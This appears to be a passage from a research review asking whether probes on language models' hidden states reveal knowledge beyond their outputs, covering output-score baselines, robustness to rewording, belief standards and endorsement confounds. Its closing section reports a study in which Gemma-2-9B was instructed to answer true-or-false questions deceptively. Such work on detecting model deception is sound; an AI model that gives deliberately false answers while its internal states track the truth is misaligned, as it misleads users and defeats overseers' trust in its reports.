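Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in the model's output scores. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems, half with valid conclusions, and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964.

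They then computed the *margin*, the output score for "yes" minus the score for "no". It was above zero on every problem, so the model always said yes. But it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy to 81% without using hidden states. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe outperformed the margin by only 0.008.

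However, a badly placed cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when the cut-off moves. They had also already compared their probe with scores taken from the output. The tasks differ too, since a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a model has to recall the name of a musician's record label.

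Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote out their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. This is a more serious problem for Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they compared their probe only with probabilities. Cues in the wording of the answers, like the repeated "Volvo", could account for part of the gap they found.

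Some disagreements remain despite all of this. A probe trained on other problems correctly classified 63% of the 82 logic problems that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. That is better than guessing, but far below the Canberra probe's perfect accuracy.

The evidence on the size of the gap between probes and answers is mixed. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, which made it possible to check which facts the models had seen. On rare facts, probes scored 84% and the models' answers 54%. These scores aren't directly comparable because probes start from a higher baseline. On questions about events after the training data ends, probes scored 51–64% and the models 33–44%. The gap also closed as the models grew. On facts from the web, the probe scored 83% and the model 70% at 7 billion parameters, but at 32 billion the probe scored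 78% and the model 80%.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. In models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one trained to reason at length, linear models on the hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than the text output did, especially for less common statistics. The linear models needed only a few dozen labelled examples. But the paper mainly compares their estimates with the model's written answer, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that this is a weak test of what the output contains.

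Published gains can also depend on the baseline and the task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that hidden states beat output probabilities by up to 32 points on multiple-choice questions. But the comparison used the length-adjusted probability of each answer, which did worse than P(True) in Gekhman and colleagues' tests. The advantage also disappeared when models wrote their own answers to trivia questions. Choosing among five answers by hidden state got 35.3% right, against 36.0% for greedy decoding.

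Other negative results are easier to reconcile with Gekhman and colleagues. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about three points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. The paper points out that a model has to compute whether to refuse a question, but needn't represent whether its answer matches the world. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to output measures raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on another task was less than 0.005, but the output measures were already close to perfect on that task.

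Both papers compare answers across different questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also found that hidden states add little across questions once difficulty is taken into account. But hidden states could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which is the comparison $K$ makes.

The advantage of a model's own hidden states may also be limited to factual tasks. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) examined questions on which models disagree. On factual tasks, a model's hidden states revealed more about its own correctness than another model's did, but in mathematics they did not.

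### One wording per question

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by averaging over every paraphrase of a question, but they tested only one wording of each question to save computing time. Their results therefore don't show whether the probe's rankings would survive rewording. For example, the probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" first might rank "BMW" first if the question were "Who makes the Volvo B58?"

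Over a full wording set, $K^* = 1$ would guarantee state safety, because the top answer is always right if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one under every wording. A high average $K$ guarantees much less. A $K$ of 0.9 over ten wordings could mean that the probe orders 90% of the pairs correctly each time. It could also mean that nine rankings are perfect and one is completely backwards, in which case state safety fails.

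Calderon and colleagues varied the wording of questions and found no significant effect on the models' answers in 104 statistical tests. But those tests compare overall performance under two styles of phrasing, so they would miss changes that cancel out, where rewording corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Faghih and colleagues found this pattern. Neither group examined hidden states, so their results can't show whether an answer decoded from those states would have stayed the same when the wording changed.

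## Whether hidden states withstand rewording better than answers do

In the Canberra example, the probe gets the right city under all ten wordings while the model's answers change. Whether hidden states in real models are that steady is an empirical question.

A direct test would count flips in both the decoded answers and the asserted ones. Take the questions a model answers correctly under some reference wording $q_0$, and find how often it goes wrong under the other wordings:

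$$F_A = \text{share of other wordings } q \text{ with } A(q) \neq c, \text{ given that } A(q_0) = c$$

Replacing the asserted answer $A$ with the decoded answer $R$ gives $F_R$. Hidden states withstand rewording better than answers do if $F_R$ is clearly lower than $F_A$. The comparison is fair only if the probe stays the same across wordings and chooses from the same options as the model. A probe that picks between Canberra and Sydney can give only one wrong answer, so it would be unfair to compare it with a model that writes freely and can give thousands.

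### Changing the probe instead of the question

The most striking figures in favour of hidden states come from Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They tested 21 open models on simple statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, such as "The city of Surat is located in India." They took the true statements that came out as true at first and measured the share that no longer did after a change, which is the *retraction rate*.

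The change involved statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others used made-up names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). In the behavioural test, Dies and colleagues put 100 of these before a statement about the real world and asked the model whether that last statement was true, false or neither. With made-up names, the median retraction rate across models was 0.51 or 0.53 for cities, depending on how they generated the names, and 0.49 or 0.67 for word meanings. Fictional statements led to fewer retractions, with medians between 0.17 and 0.34 in those two domains.

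With probes instead, the rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word meanings. For cities, answers look more than 25 times as fragile as hidden states.

But the two tests change different things. In the probe test, the model reads each real statement with nothing in front of it, so its hidden states stay the same and only the probe changes. Dies and colleagues first train the probe to separate real true statements from everything else, then move the made-up statements to the "true" side and retrain it. The low rates therefore measure how far the probe's boundary shifts when they relabel part of its training data, and can't show that the hidden states withstand a disturbance.

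The relabelling also had little chance of causing a retraction. In both rounds, the training data included about 1,500 real true statements about cities, all labelled "true", and the test used more statements of the same kind. In a simplified picture, the true statements sit at +2 on a line, the false ones at −2 and the made-up ones at 0. The first probe's boundary is near +1, because made-up statements count as not true, and the second probe's is near −1, after the relabelling. The boundary has moved past every made-up statement, but every true statement is still on the true side. A real boundary lies in a space with thousands of dimensions and can tilt as well as shift, which may explain the few retractions that did occur.

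The behavioural test has the opposite problem, since 100 lines of nonsense are a much bigger change than a rewording. So many claims about places like Norminsk may make a model more likely to choose "neither true nor false" for any statement, and Dies and colleagues count that choice as a retraction. Some of the retracted statements were also debatable to begin with, such as "A violin is a string," which the dataset labels true. Made-up statements were still more disruptive than fictional ones when the researchers used only 20 or 50 of them, and when the baseline prompt also began with true statements.

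Neither test rewords the statement itself. A better version of the experiment would keep the 100 statements in the prompt, read the hidden state of the real statement that follows them, and apply the original probe. If the probe still classified the real statement as true when the model's answer had changed, that would be good evidence that the hidden state was steadier than the answer.

### Typos, translation and odd word order

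In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the hidden states of ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by altering the text of true and false statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, and rearranged them into the word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They then measured how well a linear probe, a small neural network probe, and P(True) could still tell true from false.

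To put such different changes on one scale, they used *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to each method's AUC against perplexity. A slope of zero means the method is robust, and a steeper negative slope means it loses accuracy faster as perplexity rises.

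On simple true-or-false statements, all three methods began with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for P(True), with standard errors of 0.07 to 0.09. On this evidence, hidden states are not robust. They appear less fragile than the model's output, but this is uncertain because the difference is less than two standard errors if the estimates are independent.

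The result also depends on the model and the dataset. The table gives slopes for the linear probe and P(True) in two sizes of Llama 3.1. OpenBookQA contains questions that need some reasoning, and MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects.

| Dataset | 8B, linear probe | 8B, P(True) | 70B, linear probe | 70B, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false statements | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
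| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −1.25 | −2.14 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.78 | −1.42 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.95 | −3.35 | −0.92 |

For the 8B model, the probe has a clear lead only on TruthfulQA and a possible one on the simple statements. For the 70B model, P(True) is the steadier method on all four datasets. (It is safer to compare methods within a model than to compare the two models. A larger model may assign lower perplexity to the same damaged text, which would make its slope steeper for the same loss of accuracy.)

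On the simple statements, the linear probe had a flatter slope than P(True) in six of the ten models and a steeper one in the other four. Two of the six differ by only 0.01. In another of the six, Gemma 3 4B, the probe's slope is zero on all four datasets with no measurable error. The probe probably never learned to separate true from false there, so its performance started at chance and had no room to fall. Haller and colleagues leave the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for a similar reason, because its AUC was only 0.59 before they altered anything.

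They also checked whether hidden states are more robust for questions the model answers correctly. On MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the AUC was higher but declined just as steeply. So a correct answer to the standard wording doesn't show that the hidden state behind it would withstand rewording.

These experiments come closer to $F_R$ and $F_A$ than the relabelling test does, but they don't measure flips. Because an AUC summarises a whole dataset, it can stay the same while some statements move from the right side to the wrong side and others move the other way. P(True) is also a probability, not an assertion, and Haller and colleagues obtained it by showing the model six worked examples first.

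Not all the alterations are plausible members of a wording set, either. People mistype and ask questions in French, but few insert a punctuation mark every five characters. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this and say that natural paraphrases that keep the meaning are hard to generate automatically. Translation is the most informative of their changes because it hardly raised the perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B but cut the AUC sharply, so a probe can have trouble recovering the truth even from an ordinary sentence.

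### Fixed and refitted probes

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the data and tested it on text altered in the same way. This helps distinguish two possible reasons why a probe trained on clean text might fail on text with typos. The hidden states may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or they may still separate them but along a different direction. A new probe will succeed only in the second case.

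*The Confidence Manifold* reports an extreme example of the second case. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs questions with passages and answers. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the hidden states did contain the information, but in a direction almost at right angles to the one the TruthfulQA probes used.

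Negation seems to have a similar effect. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, the probes did as well as they had on the originals, but P(True) did noticeably worse on the negated statements.

State safety, though, requires the same readout $g$ for every wording, whereas Haller and colleagues refitted the probe for each alteration. The declines in accuracy they found still count against state safety, because an old probe is unlikely to do better than a new one. However, the new probes read the layer that had worked best on the original text, so some of the loss could come from information that had moved to another layer. When a new probe keeps its accuracy, as with negation, the result doesn't support state safety, since the old probe may still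 fail.

Training on more varied data may help a fixed probe. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored 0.39 to 0.66 on average on three other datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out of training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. One could similarly train a probe on many phrasings of a question and test it on new phrasings. The readout would then be fixed before the test, as state safety requires.

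The choice of what to reword explains part of the difference between two results mentioned earlier, an AUC of 0.926 in *The Confidence Manifold* and AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59 in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. The two results estimate different things.

The first study added stock phrases to the front of the answers but didn't change the questions. The probe read the hidden state at the last token, so the words closest to that token stayed the same. The paper describes the probe's score of 0.926 with the added phrases as a drop from 0.998, but 0.998 is its score on its own training data. On new questions with the original answers, probes on the same model scored about 0.92 to 0.94, so the added phrases had almost no effect. This is a reasonable check that the probe isn't reading the style of an answer, but it doesn't test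 whether the probe withstands a rewording of the question.

The second study did reword its questions, by replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back, with 106 questions for each method. Accuracy fell close to chance for all five models. But the probe learned to tell apart the hidden states of two copies of each model, rather than true from false within one model. One copy had been trained further on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones.

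Extra training strongly changes hidden states, whatever its content. In a control experiment, a probe could distinguish between two copies of the model trained on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of about 0.99 or more. The paper gives some evidence that this effect is mostly separate from the difference between correct and incorrect training, but the result under rewording is at best indirect evidence about truth.

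The probe's collapse on paraphrased questions is also puzzling, because the same kind of probe, trained on TruthfulQA, scored above 0.99 on MMLU questions for four of the five models. MMLU questions are much less like TruthfulQA questions than paraphrases are. If the probe's direction depended as heavily on the phrasing of the training questions as the paper concludes, the probe shouldn't have transferred to MMLU so well. Some other feature of the paraphrase test probably contributed to the collapse.

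### How far rewording moves a hidden state

*Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an ordinary wording set. The researchers wrote 76,766 questions about 4,411 facts and maths problems, varying the phrasing, format, surrounding context and language. Twenty people checked that the new versions kept the original meaning. The researchers then ran 16 models on the questions and read the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Unlike the Canberra probe, this method doesn't put a candidate answer in the input.

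Instead of training a probe for truth, they measured how far the state moved. Their measure, *latent state stability* (LSS), starts with the average hidden state for one fact under each type of change, such as all its paraphrases. It then corrects for movement that all facts share. Asking in French instead of English, for example, might shift every hidden state in much the same way. The correction $A_t$ is a combination of rotation, rescaling and shifting that the researchers fit on other facts. What remains is the movement specific to this fact:

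$$d_t = \frac{\lVert A_t(\bar{v}_t) - \bar{v}_0 \rVert}{\beta}$$

Here $\bar{v}_0$ is the state under the original question, $\bar{v}_t$ is the average state under change $t$, and $\beta$ is the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind, such as two people's native languages. Taking the median of $d_t$ over the types of change and averaging it over the last quarter of the layers gives a single number $D$. The stability score is then

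$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

A fact scores 1 if it doesn't move and 0.5 if it moves as far as the typical distance between two different facts.

The shared part of the movement is by far the larger. It made up 93% to 96% of the total squared movement in the data that Shi and colleagues analysed. They have good reasons to remove it, but a fixed probe reads the states without any correction. Suppose that a rewording adds the same vector $s$ to every hidden state. Before the sigmoid, a linear probe's score becomes

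$$w^{\top}(h + s) + b = (w^{\top}h + b) + w^{\top}s$$

Every score changes by the same amount, $w^{\top}s$. This could push all the statements across the boundary if a probe labels them one at a time. A probe that compares Canberra with Sydney under the same wording still ranks Canberra higher, because both scores change equally. Ranking candidates therefore protects against this kind of shift, but not against a rotation, which can change the order.

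Even after the correction, rewording still moves the hidden state noticeably. On factual questions, the average LSS ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, and nine of the 16 models scored below 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.41, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 1.5. In that model, changing the form of a question typically moved the state further than the distance between two different facts.

The model may still have kept the facts distinct, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a state can move a long way without getting closer to any other particular state. Shi and colleagues also replaced facts with different facts of the same kind. This changed the stability measure by 0.44 to 0.47 in the three models they checked, while changes that kept the fact altered it by only 0.12 to 0.27. So the hidden states respond more to a question's content than to its wording.

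To connect stability with answers, the researchers took items that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They computed each item's stability from some types of change and measured accuracy on a type of change they had left out. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% for high-stability items and 66.3% for low-stability items.

This result fits poorly with the idea that hidden states stay steady while answers change, since answers tended to fail where the states had moved more. But the connection is loose, since about one in six answers about stable items was wrong and two thirds of the answers about unstable items were right. Stability also adds little to predictions based on the output. When Shi and colleagues predicted which answers would fail in Qwen2.5-7B, measures based on the output had an AUC of 0.715, and adding LSS raised it to 0.717. A second measure, which tracks whether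 facts of the same kind keep their positions relative to one another, brought it to 0.733.

LSS can't establish state safety, because it doesn't measure correctness. Gemma 3 1B solved about 2% of the maths problems, but its hidden states on those problems were more stable than those of any Qwen2.5 or OLMo-2 model, including a Qwen model that solved 76%. A stable state can be wrong, and a state can also move a long way and still be right if it moves in directions that the probe ignores.

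### Where a flip arises

A rewording could cause an error at any layer. If it prevents the model from recalling Canberra, a probe will probably fail along with the answer. But if the model recalls Canberra by layer 20 and later layers then favour Sydney, a probe at layer 20 will find the right city even though the answer is wrong. Only errors of this second kind make hidden states look steadier than answers.

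The flips that *Hallucination-R1* traced seem to arise in the later layers, where the predictions under the two wordings separated. But the paper's logit lens doesn't show whether a trained probe could have found the correct answer under the paraphrase before then. The model may have had the right answer and lost it, or it may never have recalled the answer under that wording and only formed a wrong one in the later layers.

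Shi and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the original question and put it into a run on a changed version of the same question, one layer at a time. As a control, they used the state from a different item of the same kind.

| Depth in the network | Correct answer with a state from the same item | Correct answer with a state from a different item |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 38% | 36% |
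| 50–75% | 64% | 34% |
| Last quarter | 87% | 7% |

Just before the halfway point, it made almost no difference which item the state came from. By the last quarter, the transplanted state largely determined the answer. Some of this is inevitable, because the final layer's state at the last token fixes the probabilities of the next token. The middle row is more informative, and suggests that the last token gets most of its information about the fact after the halfway point, as attention brings in material from earlier in the question. A probe that reads this token too early would find little about the fact, and one that reads it very late would be reading something close to the answer.

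In two of Shi and colleagues' examples, the hidden state and the answer both went wrong. Given a different context, one model changed its answer about the location of Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Pakistan. In another language, the answer about which network made the series *Zoey 101* changed from Nickelodeon to MTV. In both cases, the hidden state moved towards the hidden states of items for which the new answer is correct. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the errors, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

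A wrong answer can therefore reflect *suppression*, where the correct answer can still be decoded from the hidden states but the model gives another, or *erasure*, where the correct answer can no longer be decoded. Suppose a user adds "My geography professor says it's Sydney", and the model switches from Canberra to Sydney. If the hint only suppresses the correct answer, the probe still ranks Canberra first and state safety still holds. If the hint erases it, the probe fails too, and neither version of safety holds.

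Telling these apart requires both the original probe and a refitted one. If the original probe still ranks Canberra first, the hint has suppressed the answer without erasing it. If the original probe fails but a new one trained on prompts with similar hints succeeds, the information has moved to a different direction. If both fail, the hint has erased the answer from that layer, but only in the sense that simple probes can no longer read it. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a hidden state almost always determines the exact prompt, so someone with a powerful enough decoder could still recover the question and look up the capital.

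Haller and colleagues found partial erasure in this sense, since even their refitted probes lost accuracy on text with typos, a much milder change than adding a professor's opinion. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements in front of each question, which would have been a good test of suppression, but they didn't read the hidden states with those statements in place.

Hints probably don't belong in a wording set. A rewording leaves the evidence unchanged, whereas a hint such as a professor's opinion adds evidence, even if the opinion is wrong. A person who defers to a mistaken professor has made a different mistake from one who gets confused by the phrase "Australia's capital". If a study counts both as flips, it may make answers look more sensitive to wording than they are.

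The token-counting experiment with Llama-3.2-3B does not have this problem, because all five prompts ask for the same count. The hidden state and the answer were both right under the "how many" wording and both wrong under two others. Under each of the remaining two wordings, either the state or the answer was right, but not both.

The logit lens read these states just before layer 26 in a model with 28 layers. The last few layers then changed a right number to a wrong one under the original wording, and a wrong number to the right one under the "tally" wording. Late layers can therefore correct an answer as well as introduce an error, and a readout taken before them misses the corrections.

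The "how many" wording is the natural reference for counting flips because it is the only one with both a correct state and a correct answer. The state is correct under one of the other four wordings, and the answer is correct under a different one. $F_R$ and $F_A$ are therefore both three in four, so the hidden states were no steadier than the answers, and both versions of safety fail. A trained probe or a reading from another layer might give a different $F_R$ for the same five runs, but $F_A$ would not change.

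## Whether a decoded answer is the model's own belief

If a probe can decode "Canberra" from a model's hidden states, those states carry information about Australia's capital. But many things carry information without believing anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a dictionary and of tracks in the snow. A person can learn from the tracks what animals have passed, even though the snow doesn't know about the animals.

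According to Hofweber and colleagues, a belief, unlike other mental states, is defective if it is false. You make a mistake if you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, but not if you only imagine it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states only need to help it predict the text, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that best. Later training that rewards truthful answers can turn these internal states into beliefs. On this view, a probe can't show whether a model has beliefs, because that depends partly on how people trained it.

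In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a test that experiments can address, namely whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to work out its output. They don't think training a model only to predict text rules this out, because evolution selected humans only for reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth at least some of the time.

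### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether a representation is a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. The Canberra probe is right ten times out of ten, but all ten concern one fact, so a probe that preferred the longer of two city names would do equally well. Testing many facts helps only partly, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled, and among those, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

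For example, Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that the probes they tested failed on negated statements. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", even if the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes were therefore detecting something that matched the truth only for sentences of the original kind.

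*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A probe that rates "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true should rate the negation as false, rate "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is in France" consistently with its parts, and give the same rating when only the wording changes. The Canberra example covers only the last of these tests, which the probe passes. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

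This standard overlaps with state safety. If a decoded answer changes with the wording, then under state safety it is a belief that could easily have been false. Herrmann and Levinstein would say it was less of a belief in the first place. So a test of state safety partly tests whether the model has a belief at all.

*Uniformity* requires the same readout to work across subjects, so the Canberra probe should also work for chemistry or music. Published probes often fail this requirement. For example, the TruthfulQA probes in *The Confidence Manifold* did worse than chance on another dataset. But Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that recorded truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, although no single probe could read them all.

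*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it computes its output. Outputs depend on more than beliefs, so the three Sydney answers don't settle whether the model does this, even though they seem to suggest it doesn't. A liar, for example, relies on true beliefs to give false answers. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend changing the representation and seeing how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this by asking a model whether statements were true, altering its hidden states along a supposed truth direction, and checking how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed.

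The Canberra probe therefore scores well on part of one standard. To conclude that the answer it decodes is the model's belief, one has to rule out other reasons why the probe might succeed.

### Answers that the probe works out

The hidden states may contain only the information needed to compute the answer, with the probe doing the computation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* describes a test of this in which researchers gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 652 + 185 and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign.

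At layer 5, small neural-network probes could read each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could reliably recover the first digit of the result until much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as they could read both numbers. So the model seems to do at least some of the addition between layer 5 and the later layers. But reading one digit is easier than reading several and adding them, so a probe that can't do the whole sum at layer 5 might still finish a partly completed one at layer 20.

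The worry that the probe supplies the answer itself is smaller for a question about Australia's capital, because nobody can work out the answer from the question. The probe could only have learned the fact from its own training examples, and leaving Australia out of them prevents that. For sums, logic problems and questions about a supplied text, the prompt contains everything needed, so the probe could work out the answer even if the test questions were kept out of its training.

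For such tasks, a better check is to give a similar classifier the raw input instead of the hidden states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with language models playing simple games against an opponent whose strategy they had to infer. A linear model that saw only the game's history and payoffs came close to the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each move, which is little more than counting. But it was near chance at identifying the opponent's type. The probe did better on that task, and since it was also linear, the language model must have done the harder part of the inference.

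Another check is to probe a network that has learned nothing. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches. They used probes to identify the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent, and whether the whole sketch had too few, too many or the right number of constraints. They also probed copies of the models whose weights were random. They scored the probes from 0 to 1, giving each category equal weight.

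| Task | Guessing | Random weights | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two elements | 0.13 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Constraints on the whole sketch | 0.33 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

A network with random weights has no beliefs about geometry, yet it scores about 0.68 on the second task. A trained model's score of 0.73 is therefore weak evidence that the model understands the sketch.

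### What another model's states would reveal

A probe may also succeed by reading something about the question that isn't specific to the model, such as how obscure the topic is. *Masked by Consensus* tests for this by comparing two kinds of probe, both trained to predict, from the question alone, whether a target model would answer it correctly. A *self-probe* reads the target's own hidden states, and a *peer-probe* reads another model's hidden states for the same question.

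On full test sets, the self-probe had no consistent advantage over peer-probes. The researchers suspected this was because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. The models' results matched on about 80% of the factual questions, so a peer's chance of success was a good guide to the target's. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the self-probe had an advantage for facts but not for mathematics. On two trivia datasets, its AUC was 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best peer-probe's, even with a 32-billion-parameter model among the peers. The advantage emerged about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which is consistent with it coming from each model's own recall.

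These differences are small, and most of what such probes detect is evidently not private to the model. But the Canberra probe can't succeed by detecting how hard a question is, because it compares answers to the same question.

The Canberra probe also shouldn't have to beat a peer-probe. If researchers trained a probe on a second model's states to rank Canberra against Sydney, it would probably do just as well, because the second model was also trained on text about Australia. Similarly, if two people both pass a test on the capital, that doesn't mean either of them knows it any less. Matching performance counts against belief only when the probes are predicting something that differs between the models, such as their mistakes.

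If a probe reads a model's beliefs, it should decode a false answer when the model has a false belief. Success on true facts can't test this. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a related requirement from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Training a probe on correct answers works against this requirement, because every false belief the probe decodes during training counts as an error.

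### Recall, truth and the model's own judgement

Another explanation is that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) compares two kinds of wrong answer. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably using a real association between Obama and Chicago, while a model that names a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about has no such association.

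To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name of the subject and measured how much the output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as *associated*. In LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 correct answers. Existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69.

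Associated errors and correct answers resemble each other partly because the sorting method selected both for depending on attention to the subject. But Cheang and colleagues also found similarities they hadn't used for sorting, such as the size of the subject's hidden states. Training the models to refuse worked for 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

"Sydney" is a clear example of an associated error. In the study, about 29% of wrong answers about the most popular subjects were associated errors, against 1% for the least popular, so these errors matter for a subject like Australia. Canberra is also a better test case than Paris, because a probe that measured only the strength of an association with the country would rank Paris first for France but could easily rank Sydney first for Australia.

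Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, raises a further possibility, that the probe reads whether the model would endorse an answer. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models, kept one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. This gives four groups of answers, whose average hidden states can be called:

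| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | $\mu_A$ | $\mu_B$ |
| **Incorrect** | $\mu_C$ | $\mu_D$ |

The hidden states come from the end of the answer, before the model sees the follow-up question. Most answers are in groups A and D, so a probe trained to separate correct from incorrect ones mainly learns the direction $\mu_A - \mu_D$. That direction is the sum of two others:

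$$\mu_A - \mu_D = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\big]}_{\text{correctness}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\big]}_{\text{endorsement}}$$

Comparing group B (truths the model rejected) with group C (errors it endorsed) shows whether a probe tracks correctness or endorsement more closely. A probe that tracks correctness should rank B above C, and one that tracks endorsement should rank C above B. Lu took directions from maths questions and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In every case, the endorsement direction did better than chance and the correctness direction did worse. Even a direction fitted only to the correctness labels ranked the endorsed errors above the rejected truths.

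That last direction was the average difference between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. So ranking answers within a question, which removes the effect of difficulty, doesn't remove the effect of endorsement. (Lu kept only questions that the model sometimes gets right and judgements it made confidently, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.)

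A readout that follows the model's own verdict even when the verdict is wrong is a poor truth detector, but it behaves as a readout of belief should. If the same holds for the Canberra model, the probe would have found something close to P(True). The divergence would then be between two kinds of answer, and the hidden states would match one of them.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

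A probe can read information that doesn't affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of, in this case, 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 11% to 14% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

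Removing 16 features that appeared in both lists changed the model's answer on about 12% of statements. Removing 16 of the features best aligned with the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed less than 1%. Much of what the probe weights most heavily therefore has little effect on the answer. But removing the probe's whole direction changed 18%, so the direction contains something the model uses, along with a good deal it doesn't use.

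It is less clear that the model uses the decoded answer as a belief. In one run with the shared features, 90 of 800 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so about 74 of the 90 must have gone from right to wrong. The model's instructions were to answer wrongly, so these changes made it better at deceiving, whereas losing a true belief should have made it worse. The features may have been pushing the model towards saying "True" about true statements, whatever its instructions.

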